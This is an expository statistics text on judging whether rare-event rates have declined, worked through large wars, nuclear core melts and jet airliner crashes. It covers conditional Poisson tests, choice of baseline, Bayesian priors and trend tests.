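The rate of large wars roughly halved compared with the whole period before 1940, from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.8, but the fall isn't statistically significant. The rate fell by 80% compared with the years from 1914 to 1939, and chance looks like a very poor explanation for that drop. It hardly fell compared with the years before 1914.

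### Why the worst years make a bad baseline

The period 1914–1939 is known as violent because so many large wars began in it, so using it as the baseline means selecting a run of bad years after seeing the results. An observed rate reflects both the true rate and luck. Among many periods with the same true rate, the one with the most events was usually unlucky, and there is no reason for the bad luck to continue. The next period will then tend to look better even if nothing has changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For the same reason, a safety measure that a company introduces just after its worst year will tend to look more effective than it is.

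Under the stationary model, with a constant rate of 24 large wars in 181 years, a 27-year period has about 3.6 large wars on average. The chance of ten or more in one particular 27-year period is about 0.4%, but the chance of such a run somewhere in a record of nearly two centuries is the 10.7% that Clauset found. After the run ends, the expected number of large wars in the next 64 years is 8.5, whereas a forecast based on 1914–1939 would have been 24.6. The observed rate should therefore have fallen by about two-thirds after 1939 even with no change in the true rate, so the choice of baseline can explain most of the 80% fall.

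This argument assumes that the two world wars and the conflicts around them were a run of bad luck, but alliances, mass conscription and unstable empires may have raised the rate of large wars after 1914. If so, the fall after 1945 was also real, even if it only returned the rate to its nineteenth-century level. The p-value of 0.003 can't distinguish bad luck from a real increase, because it doesn't account for how the baseline was selected. The longer baseline of 1823–1939 is safer because it includes both peaceful and violent years, but it averages over any real change in the rate during that period.

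### How long the quiet must last

Clauset also calculates, in four steps, how long the post-war pattern would have to continue before a stationary model could no longer explain it.

1. Extend each simulated history beyond 2003. In every future year a new war begins with a fixed probability of about 0.52, which gives one war every 1.91 years on average.
2. Draw the size of each new war from the historical sizes, as before.
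3. Extend the real record by assuming that large wars continue at the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years.
4. Find the first year in which 95% of the simulated histories have accumulated more large wars than the extended real record.

The postwar pattern of few large wars would have to continue for about 100 years from 2003 before it could be distinguished from sampling noise. Even with no further large wars anywhere, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Aaron Clauset's 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years. He suggested in an interview with Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model with more information, such as where wars took place and who fought them, might shorten the wait somewhat.

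The conditional test needs less time. With 19 large wars in 1823–1939 as the baseline and one large war every 12.8 years from 1940 on, the one-sided p-value falls below 5% and stays there from about 2044. A two-sided test would take decades longer. Part of the gap between this date and Clauset's comes from the comparison rate. His simulations draw war sizes from the whole record, including the quiet years, which implies one large war about every 7.5 years. The conditional test uses the older rate of one every 6.2 years, which is easier to distinguish from the post-war rate because it is further from it. His simulations also start in 1823, so their running total includes chance variation from the older years.

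Either way, the wait is long because large wars are rare. Clauset says that the small sample surely lowers the power of any test. With 19 large wars in the older period, the conditional test would have detected a decline only if there had been three or fewer in 1940–2003. If the true rate had been 19 in 117 years and had halved in 1940, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been only about 24%.

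The exact interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.33, so the counts are compatible with anything from an 86% fall to a rise of a third. Clauset argues that any change after 1945 can't have been dramatic, since the record is still consistent with a stationary model, but the counts don't support so strong a limit.

### Changes in the sizes of wars

Several groups have estimated the date of any change from the data, as in the analyses of mine explosions. They mostly look for a change in the sizes of wars, whereas the conditional test concerns the number of large ones. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, fit a model to the whole distribution of battle deaths in 95 interstate wars. They find evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. An earlier analysis by the same Norwegian group put the clearest change in 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace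 Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The fifteen-year difference between the two estimates shows that such data can date a change only roughly.

Fagan and colleagues use a method that assumes no particular form for the distribution and can find several changes in the same series. It adds a change point only if the improvement in fit exceeds a penalty. The penalty is hard to choose when the distribution has heavy tails, because a single huge war can look like the start of a new era. They therefore tried two versions on artificial data. One often detected many changes in data that had none. The other made this error less often but was worse at locating real changes. The researchers trust a date most when both versions agree on it.

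In the unadjusted Correlates of War data, which here include civil and colonial wars, both versions detect a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. This supports the view that the first half of the twentieth century really was different. If it was, the fall after 1950 was not just regression to the mean. Other datasets and adjustments add possible changes around 1840, in the 1880s, in the 1930s and in 1994.

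The dates are not precise. In simulated series of 600 wars with one known change, only 32% of the change points found by the better version were within eight wars (about three years in the historical record) of the true one. The analysis also uses the order of the wars but not the time between them, so it would not have detected a change if wars of every size had become half as frequent after 1950.

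Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached the opposite conclusion in 2016, using methods designed for extreme events and a dataset that goes back to the year 60. According to Fagan and colleagues, Cirillo and Taleb found no evidence of a change in either the timing or the sizes of wars. Their argument rests on the heavy tail of war sizes. If the largest wars are centuries apart, seventy years without one is weak evidence about their true rate. The argument is sound, but it applies only to the largest wars, and smaller ones may or may not have declined. The dataset is also unpublished, so Spagat and colleagues set the study aside.

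A power law can't continue upwards without limit, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb proposed a transformation of the data that builds in this limit. Fagan and colleagues applied it and found that it rarely altered the change points, although in one combined dataset it moved a change point from 1913 to 1936. Clauset's extrapolation, reported in Nautilus, gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. He sees this as a reason to doubt that the same process has operated throughout human history, since it would probably have produced such a war already. He claims stability only for the last two centuries.

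### Wars per person and wars per pair of states

The tests so far measure exposure in years. But world population and the number of states have both grown several-fold since 1823, so each year there are now more people who could die in a war and more governments that could start one. Adjusting for this growth affects the result more than any choice of statistical test.

The argument for dividing by population is that the result approximates the risk to a person alive at the time. Spagat and colleagues compare this with homicide. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its rate per person was less than a sixteenth as high. The rate is useful for judging personal safety and the count for judging the total loss of life.

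In almost every study, adjusting for population strengthens the evidence of decline. Spagat and van Weezel's *On the Decline of War* (2018) responded to Clauset's test. It considered only 1945 and 1950 as dates of change, and found evidence of a shift to smaller wars in 1950 when measuring size by battle deaths per 100,000 of world population. Van Weezel calculates the probability that the proportion of large wars fell, averaged over different definitions of "large". This probability is at most 0.37 for any date when he uses unadjusted deaths, but when he divides deaths by world population it is highest, at least 0.66, if the newer period begins in 1947. He calls this a likely decline.

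The effect is just as strong on the counts of large wars. World population averaged very roughly 1.5 billion in 1823–1939 and 4 billion in 1940–2003. Measuring exposure in person-years instead of calendar years raises the newer period's share of the total from 35% to about 59%. The p-value for 5 large wars in the newer period against 19 in the earlier one then drops from 0.10 to about 0.0001.

Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes what it needs to show. It is a valid test of the process that produces wars only if each additional person adds equally to the violence, wherever that person lives. Doubling Canada's population would then have to make a war in Yemen proportionally worse. He says there is little evidence that war grows in proportion to population. Because population has risen so much, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if the number and size of wars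 stay the same.

A similar argument can be made for measuring opportunity by the number of pairs of states, since a war between states needs at least two of them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n states, so 20 states form 190 pairs and 200 states form 19,900. If the number of wars per year stayed constant during that growth, the rate per pair would fall by 99%. Clauset replies that pairs of states do not produce wars independently or with equal probability. Most pairs are far apart and have little to fight about, and one war can involve many pairs at once.

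These objections are strong against population or pairs as a model of how wars arise, but the risk per person is still meaningful. It can have fallen even if large wars still occur at the same rate, and Nautilus quotes Clauset as accepting that both may be true. Anyone who claims that war has declined therefore has to specify whether they mean the number of wars or the number relative to something else, such as population.

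Counting battle deaths has a related weakness. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, has argued that better military medicine turns deaths into injuries, so a modern war can fall below a death threshold that the same fighting would once have exceeded. Spagat and colleagues accept this but count the lives saved as part of the decline. That choice again depends on whether the subject is the danger to soldiers or the amount of fighting.

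### A different list of wars

The choice of wars matters as much as the choice of denominator. Spagat and colleagues criticise the Correlates of War list because it includes a conflict from before the First World War only if Britain or France recognised the participants as states. As a result, the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite the colonial conquests of those years. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and so hides a later decline. They instead use Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that doesn't require participants to be recognised states. Each war involved direct battles between military organisations and, with a few exceptions, at least 500 battlefield deaths.

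There were 203 such wars in the 151 years up to 1950 and 49 in the 61 years after, compared with the 82 that the older rate would have produced. Spagat and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001, but they treat the older rate as if it were known exactly. The conditional test accounts for uncertainty in that rate and gives about 0.0005, which is still very strong evidence. The correction matters more for wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, where it raises the p-value from slightly above 0.03 to about 0.06.

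Project Mars records about 1.5 wars a year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950, and 0.80 after 1950. The post-1950 rate is far below the nineteenth-century rate but not clearly below the rate for 1900 to 1950. For the latter comparison, Spagat and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, and the conditional test gives 0.11. The case for a decline in wars of all sizes in Project Mars therefore depends on comparing the present with the nineteenth century, whereas the case for a decline in large wars in the Correlates of War data depends on comparing it with the early twentieth.

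The new data show no decline in the rate of the very largest wars compared with the whole earlier period. Project Mars has 10 wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths in the 151 years up to 1950 and 4 in the 61 years after, almost the same rate. Seven of the earlier 10 began after 1900, so using the first half of the twentieth century as the baseline would again create a large apparent fall, but with so few wars it would not be significant (p = 0.18). The best-supported conclusion is that conventional wars as a whole became less frequent, but there are too few of the most destructive ones to tell whether they did too.

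Spagat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the war that began with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was almost certainly already among the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. They calculate that a fourth war of that size beginning between 2012 and 2031 would rule out a statistically significant decline in this group, but that their result for wars of all sizes is very unlikely to be reversed.

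Suppose that no war between states that began in 2004–2021 reached Clauset's threshold for a large war. There would then have been 5 large wars in the 82 years to the end of 2021. The conditional test against 1823–1939 would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.031 (0.062 two-sided), so a claim of decline would have passed the one-sided test. Adding Ukraine as a sixth large war raises the one-sided p-value to 0.055 at the end of 2022, and two more years without another large war would lower it to 0.049.

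## Nuclear reactor accidents, and what prior assumptions add to a short record

The record of nuclear core melts is even shorter than the record of large wars, which has two dozen events. In a core melt, the fuel rods overheat and melt, releasing a huge amount of radioactivity inside the reactor and sometimes outside it. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. They base this on four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. Their *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018) gives the exact interval as one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

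With about 440 reactors in the world, that rate means a core melt about every eight years. By the square-root formula for statistical power, detecting a halving of the rate requires about 36 events in the older cohort, which would take 300 years to accumulate at this pace. Analysts have therefore turned to other sources of information, mainly engineers' calculations of how reactors fail and the much larger number of lesser incidents. Both help, but each relies on an assumption that can't be checked with so few core melts.

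### Which accidents count

There is no official public list of nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency rates events on a seven-level scale called INES, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima are level 7, but doesn't publish a historical record. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 14% chance of at least one level 7 accident somewhere in the world within five years, and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above.

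Sources disagree even on the number of core melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five, depending on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima are one event or three. Rose and Sweeting count them as one, because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts three, because each reactor also contributes its own operating time to the exposure. Counting three suits an estimate of how many reactors melt per reactor-year. Counting one is better for a test based on the Poisson model, which assumes independent events, because the three melts were plainly not independent.

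Raju's list includes partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), which Rose and Sweeting leave out, but omits one at Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), which they include. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses a list of ten that includes all of these and accidents at three early experimental reactors in the United States.

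This comparison of the lists divides the record at the end of 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. Rose and Sweeting report that the world's fleet grew only from 420 to about 450 reactors after the mid-1980s. An average of 435 gives the newer cohort (1987–2011) about 10,900 reactor-years, or 74% of the exposure, and leaves about 3,900 for the years before.

| Events counted | To end of 1986 | 1987–2011 | One-sided p-value, conditional test |
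|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting's core melts | 3 | 1 | 0.059 |
| Raju's core melts, Fukushima as one | 4 | 2 | 0.045 |
| Raju's core melts, Fukushima as three | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Raju's large releases of radioactivity, Fukushima as one | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's core melts | 8 | 2 | 0.0006 |

The second row is significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.090). The first row is so close to the threshold that its significance depends on the rough figure for exposure. An average fleet of 450 reactors would give p = 0.044, and one of 420 would give p = 0.076.

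Only the last row shows a clear decline, largely because it includes experimental reactors, all of which melted down before 1970. An accident at an experimental reactor should be counted only if the exposure includes the operating time of all experimental reactors. Such accidents are also weak evidence about commercial plants, which have different designs and operators. The strongest evidence of decline therefore comes from the list whose older and newer cohorts are least alike.

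### Three studies of learning over time

Splitting the record at one date ignores when in each period the accidents happened. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque instead fit a Poisson regression, as in the analysis of mine explosions, to the ten core melts in their data. They estimate that the rate fell by about 11% a year, and the estimate is four times its standard error. But half of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when the world had few reactors, so the result again depends heavily on the early experimental reactors.

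Rose and Sweeting consider four core melts too few to reveal learning, so they turn to less severe incidents. They assume the rate per reactor is α e^(−βN), where N is the number of reactor-years accumulated worldwide, and test whether β is zero. A list from the *Guardian* newspaper has 16 incidents of INES level 2 or higher at power plants. For these, the estimated rate falls only from 0.0012 to 0.0009 per reactor-year, with a p-value of 0.78. A longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool has 99 events that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. For these, the estimated rate falls from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, with a p-value of 0.029.

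The two results are consistent with each other. The standard error from the *Guardian* list is so large that the data are compatible with anything from an 84% fall over the whole period to a nearly fourfold rise, and the fall in Sovacool's data lies well within that range. Sovacool's list may cover countries unevenly. The United States accounts for 54 of its events, but the rate in other countries would imply about 15. As Rose and Sweeting say, American reactors may have had more accidents or American sources may have reported more of them, and we can't tell which from the list.

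Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, 2017) count events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices, reasoning that expensive accidents are harder to miss. They divide each year's count by the number of reactors in operation. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl and then settled at about 0.003 events per reactor per year, or just over one event a year worldwide. In the 2015 preprint, separate trends before and after Chernobyl fit better than a single trend, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The decline within the post-Chernobyl period is not statistically significant.

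This is the best evidence of the three that something improved, because it rests on about a hundred events. However, the companion article *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) explains that these events come from the whole fuel cycle, including mines, enrichment plants and waste stores. The exposure counts only reactors, so the measured rate would fall if the industry ran fewer of these other facilities per reactor, even if no reactor became safer.

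### Updating a prior with a count

A Bayesian analysis, like the one that dated the decline in mine explosions, can combine the few core melts with other knowledge through its prior. For the true rate λ of a Poisson count, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

The shape a acts like a number of events already seen and the rate parameter b like the exposure in which they occurred. The mean is a/b. The probability of k events in exposure t is proportional to λ^k e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives

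λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + k and rate parameter b + t. Updating therefore only takes two additions.

Larger values of a and b express more confidence. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) uses a = 54.5 and b = 1,750 for the loss of a plant's outside power supply, a common event with a well-known rate of about 0.03 per reactor-year. For a large break in the cooling circuit of a pressurised water reactor, it uses a = 0.3 and b = 50,800. The mean is then about one break per 170,000 reactor-years, but the distribution is so wide that a single observed break would more than quadruple the mean.

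To compare two cohorts, one updates a prior for each and asks how probable it is that the newer rate is the lower. Let the older cohort's posterior have parameters A₁ and B₁ and the newer one's A₂ and B₂. If A₁ and A₂ are whole numbers, the answer is the probability of at least A₂ successes in A₁ + A₂ − 1 trials, each with probability of success

s = B₂ / (B₁ + B₂)

This is because a gamma variable with whole-number shape A has the same distribution as the waiting time for the A-th event in a Poisson process. The newer rate is lower when the second process reaches its A₂-th event before the first reaches its A₁-th.

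Raju uses a flat prior (a = 1, b = 0), which treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand. With Rose and Sweeting's counts of 3 accidents in 3,900 reactor-years and 1 in 10,900, the posteriors have shapes 4 and 2, and s is 0.74. The probability of at least 2 successes in 5 trials is then 98%.

That sounds more decisive than a p-value of 0.059, although the data are the same. The conditional test is the same calculation with a = 0 for the older cohort and a = 1 for the newer, which is a prior tilted against a decline. With so few events, adding or removing one imaginary accident in the prior is enough to affect the result.

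### Priors from engineering

The nuclear industry's own estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could melt the core, estimate from experience how often each component fails, and combine the probabilities. The first large American study, WASH-1400 in 1975, estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,500. A second, NUREG-1150 in 1990, gave an average of roughly one in 11,000. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque turn the 1975 upper bound into a prior with a = 1 and b = 3,500, and the 1990 figure into one with a = 1 and b = 10,000. The table shows the results of applying each prior to both cohorts.

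| Prior | a | b | Older rate, one in | Newer rate, one in | Probability that the newer rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 975 | 5,450 | 98% |
| WASH-1400, upper bound | 1 | 3,500 | 1,850 | 7,200 | 95% |
| NUREG-1150 | 1 | 10,000 | 3,475 | 10,450 | 91% |
| NUREG-1150, held ten times as firmly | 10 | 100,000 | 7,990 | 10,080 | 72% |

The same four accidents give a probability of decline from 72% to 98%, depending on the prior. Each prior pulls the two cohorts' estimated rates together because it adds the same imaginary experience to both, and in the last row this experience far outweighs the real record. With a 95% threshold for claiming a decline, the first and third priors lead to opposite conclusions.

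The choice of prior can also raise the probability of a decline. Suppose an analyst uses WASH-1400's upper bound for the older cohort and NUREG-1150 for the newer, reasoning that each describes the reactors of its time. The probability of a decline is then 98% again, but it was already 74% before the accident record was included, because the two priors assume most of the improvement that the data were supposed to test. Separate priors for old and new reactors are legitimate only if the evidence behind them is independent of the claim being tested.

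The effect of the event list also depends on the prior. If the three Fukushima reactors count separately on Raju's list, the flat prior gives 94% and the NUREG-1150 prior gives 73%. With Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list, both priors give at least 99%.

Whether engineering estimates deserve this influence is disputed. Raju objects to the way they multiply small probabilities. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled twelve of them at once. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in a hundred billion years. Raju also tests manufacturers' figures for new designs, such as Areva's estimate of about one core melt in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR. Indian officials quoted a rate of one in ten million reactor-years for another reactor. Even under assumptions favourable to the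 industry, the historical record leaves a probability of about 4 × 10^(−24) that the true rate is that low.

Specialists in risk assessment reply, as Wheatley and colleagues report, that many assessments cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, so their results were never estimates of the total risk. The old fleet's accidents also can't directly refute a claim about a new design. But such a figure is still unsuitable as a prior for the old fleet, because a rate of one in 1.4 million implies about 0.01 core melts in the whole period to 2011, and there were at least four. A prior should at least make the observed total unsurprising before anyone uses it to compare two parts of that total.

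### Lesser incidents as a substitute

Ayoub and colleagues define a precursor as an event that resembles the start of an accident and could have become one if more had gone wrong. One example is a pump failure that a backup contained. Precursors are frequent enough for ordinary statistical tests. According to Wheatley and colleagues, French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety.

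The argument from precursors to core melts needs one more quantity, the probability c that a precursor develops into a core melt. The rate of core melts is the rate of precursors multiplied by c, so

rate ratio for core melts = rate ratio for precursors × (c_new / c_old)

If c, the number of core melts per precursor, is constant, a fall in the rate of precursors proves a proportional fall in the rate of core melts. But if precursors halve while c doubles, the risk of a core melt is unchanged. Observing more precursors doesn't help distinguish these cases, because only core melts provide evidence about c.

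The relationship between small and large nuclear events seems to have changed. Wheatley and colleagues compare the costs of events before and after 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest losses grew much larger relative to the rest, giving the costs a heavy tail like that of war deaths. The difference between the two periods has a p-value of 0.015. The researchers think it plausible that fuller reporting of small events explains part of this difference. A change in reporting would distort a comparison of precursors just as badly, because a plant that starts recording its minor faults appears to become more dangerous.

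The most serious accidents may also have different causes from smaller events. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, which draws on a large database of precursors, finds a separate runaway pattern among the largest events and attributes 95% of the risk to factors outside the plant. Better pumps, for example, would reduce the number of precursors but not the chance of a tsunami.

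Regulators reduce the problem by weighting precursors rather than counting them equally. In precursor analysis, an engineer enters the failures that occurred into a risk model and calculates the probability that they would have led to core damage. An event with a one in a hundred chance of core damage counts a hundred times as much as one with a one in ten thousand chance. The sum of these probabilities, divided by the reactor-years, estimates the rate of core damage. This method accounts for changes in the mix of precursors, but the values of c now come from the same kind of model that failed to predict Fukushima. Ayoub and colleagues add a term for causes that disable several systems at once, but their models still cover only accidents that begin inside the plant.

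### Recalculating after an accident

People rarely recalculate the rate of core melts in years without an accident. Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper published an estimate by Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque discuss. Dessus and Laponche divided four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by thirty years and the number of reactors. This gave 0.49 for France and 1.22 for the European Union, and they concluded that an accident in Europe was certain.

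The figure of 1.22 is an expected number of accidents, not a probability. Under the Poisson model, it corresponds to a 70% chance of at least one. The figure is also inflated by the timing of the calculation. If events occur at a constant rate λ and the rate is estimated at the moment of the n-th event, the estimate n/T is on average too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), because the period always ends with an event and excludes the quiet time after it. Using n − 1 in place of n removes the bias. Counting Fukushima as one event and applying this correction lowers the chance for Europe to 26%. The same correction changes Rose and Sweeting's estimate from one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years to one in about 4,900.

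Tests of decline have the same problem. On Rose and Sweeting's list, the conditional test gives a p-value of 0.020 at the end of 2010, when the newer cohort had no core melts, and 0.059 a year later. Ten more years without an accident would bring it back down to 0.028. Placing the boundary between cohorts just after an accident lowers the p-value, because the accident then counts toward the older cohort. If the boundary had been the end of 1985 instead of the end of 1986, Chernobyl would have counted toward the newer cohort and the p-value would have been 0.24.

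How much one accident should change the estimate depends on how quickly the model discounts past events. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fit four models to their ten core melts with and without Fukushima. Including Fukushima raises both the constant-rate estimate and the gamma–Poisson estimate with the NUREG-1150 prior by 8%, because both models spread the new accident over all 14,500 reactor-years. The model with a steady downward trend more than triples its estimate. The fourth model discounts past events by about 19% a year, so by 2010 an accident from 1989 had about 1% of its original weight. Fukushima multiplies this model's estimate by 44, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten.

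They prefer the fourth model because a test rejects equal weights for old and new events, and they take this as evidence that accidents are not independent. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), reports that independence fails once the count includes less serious accidents. But the discounting model in the 2012 paper has no trend, so a steadily falling rate could also lead the test to reject equal weights, by making old events a poor guide to the current rate. The model's estimate for 2011 is also hard to believe, because it implies nearly one core melt a year among the world's 433 reactors, while their own list has ten in half a century.

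## Airliner crashes across successive generations of jets

Fatal crashes of jet airliners are common enough that the choice of prior matters much less than it does for core melts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents and 998 million departures from 1959 to 2025. Successive generations of jets are hard to compare, however, because they have made very different numbers of flights, in different decades and for different airlines.

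Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers into four generations by cockpit technology. It averages each generation's accident rate over ten years because single years vary too much. The table gives the last ten-year average for each generation.

| Generation | First service | New technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
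|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | Boeing 727, first 737s, Concorde | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | Later 737s, 757, MD-11 | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | A320, A350, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers transmit the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and block manoeuvres that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

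The rate falls by 98% from the first generation to the fourth, but only the last two rates cover the same years. Generation 4's ten-year rate of 0.04 probably reflects fewer than ten accidents, since its jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground lowers the rate to 0.02.

Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Boeing therefore still lists the 787, the type that crashed, with no losses. The definition of a generation also affects the comparison, because Airbus built the aircraft that made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Comparing generations 3 and 4 therefore partly compares Airbus with its competitors.

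### Exposure offsets and a test for trend

The Boeing 737 allows a narrower comparison, because four successive series have been used for broadly similar flying. The table counts fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair, known as fatal hull losses. Boeing publishes counts and rates for each series, and the number of departures is calculated by dividing all hull losses, fatal or not, by the hull-loss rate.

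| Series | Hull losses with deaths | Departures (millions) | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 51 | 58.5 | 0.87 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 21 | 77.3 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 143.8 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 |

The MAX has had the fewest crashes of the four series, but it has made only about a twentieth as many flights as the series before it. The number of flights is a better measure of exposure than hours in the air, because the danger is concentrated at the start and end of a flight. In the ten years to 2025, landing took up 1% of flight time but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents, while cruising took up 57% and accounted for 10%.

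The Poisson regression for mine explosions could ignore exposure because every year was equally long. To compare aircraft series, it needs an extra term:

log μ_i = log t_i + α + β × x_i

Here μ_i is the expected number of crashes in cohort i, t_i is its exposure in flights, and x_i is its position in the order (0, 1, 2, ...). The regression estimates α and β, but log t_i is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the number of flights doubles the expected number of crashes. The ratio of each cohort's crash rate to that of the cohort before it is e^β.

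For the first three 737 series, the best-fitting β is −1.20, with a standard error of 0.15. The rate therefore fell by about 70% from each series to the next, with an interval of 60% to 78%. The fitted counts are 51.3, 20.3 and 11.3, close to the actual 51, 21 and 11.

The Cochran–Armitage test reaches a verdict without fitting a model. It treats every flight as a trial that either ends in a crash or doesn't, and asks whether the proportion of crashes changes steadily across the cohorts. Let cohort i have y_i events in n_i trials, let N be the total number of trials, and let p be the overall proportion of events. The test statistic is

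Z = Σ x_i (y_i − n_i p) / √{ p (1 − p) [ Σ n_i x_i² − (Σ n_i x_i)² / N ] }

and it is approximately standard normal if the true proportion is the same in every cohort. The calculation for the three series takes three steps.

1. Score each crash by its series, 0, 1 or 2, and add up the scores: 21 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 43.
2. If the rate had never changed, the 83 crashes would divide in proportion to departures, about 17.4, 22.9 and 42.7. The expected sum of scores is then 108.3.
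3. The denominator, which is the standard deviation of that sum, is 7.23. So Z = (43 − 108.3)/7.23 = −9.0.

Chance can't plausibly explain a value that low. This test, like the Laplace test, is a simplified way to check whether β is zero. Crashes are so rare that the factor 1 − p makes no practical difference. The scores do matter, and the analyst has to choose them before seeing the counts. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 assume that each new series brings the same percentage change in the crash rate.

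The 737 counts are large enough for any test to detect the decline. With fewer events, a test for a trend across all the generations is much more effective than comparing them in pairs. Suppose four generations with equal exposure had 10, 7, 5 and 3 crashes. The conditional test gives one-sided p-values of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.36 for the three steps from one generation to the next, so none of the steps is significant. Comparing the oldest generation with the newest gives 0.046, which is not significant after correction for the six possible pairs. The trend test gives Z = −2.06 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

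If the true rate fell by 30% with each generation, starting from an expected 10 crashes, the trend test would detect the decline roughly 60% of the time. The square-root formula gives a comparison of the first two generations less than a 20% chance of detecting it, and a comparison of the oldest with the newest, corrected for testing six pairs, about a 30% chance. Most of the trend test's advantage comes from running one test instead of six, so an analyst who had decided in advance to compare only the oldest and newest generations would have nearly as much power.

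A significant trend doesn't mean that the rate fell at every step. With counts of 20, 5, 5 and 5 and equal exposure, Z is −3.4, although the rate didn't fall after the second generation. The bad first cohort produces the whole trend, much as the early experimental reactors did for core melts. The simplest check is to remove the oldest cohort and repeat the test. For the 737, removing the -100 and -200 still leaves a p-value of 0.0004 in the conditional test on the next two series. The trend test can also miss a reversal at the end of the sequence. Adding the MAX changes Z only from −9.0 to −8.6, although its rate is more than three times that of the series before it.

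### Concorde and the 737 MAX

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal crash until July 2000, when one caught fire on take-off from Paris and crashed, killing everyone on board. By then Concordes had made about 80,000 flights, roughly as many as the 737-600 to -900 made every few days at their peak. The single crash raised Concorde's fatal crash rate from zero to 12.5 per million flights, far above that of any type in wide use.

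Before Concorde's crash, the rule of three put the upper limit on its fatal crash rate at about 37 per million flights, more than forty times the rate of the first 737s, so its perfect record was no reason to call it safe. After the crash, the exact interval ran from 0.3 to 70 per million. At the first 737s' rate of 0.87 per million, 80,000 flights would produce at least one fatal crash about 7% of the time. At 3.04 per million, the rate for the jets that Boeing groups as no longer in service, the chance is 22%. The crash was therefore weak evidence that Concorde was more dangerous than other jets of its era.

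After one crash, correcting for the timing of the calculation, as with the estimates made just after Fukushima, gives a rate of zero. No single estimate is useful at that point, so only the interval is worth reporting.

The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after which regulators grounded it. By then it had made roughly half a million flights. At the previous series' rate of 0.08 crashes per million flights, the expected number of crashes was about 0.04. The conditional test gives a probability of 0.0009 for two or more crashes. If the MAX had made a million flights by then, the probability would still be 0.0035.

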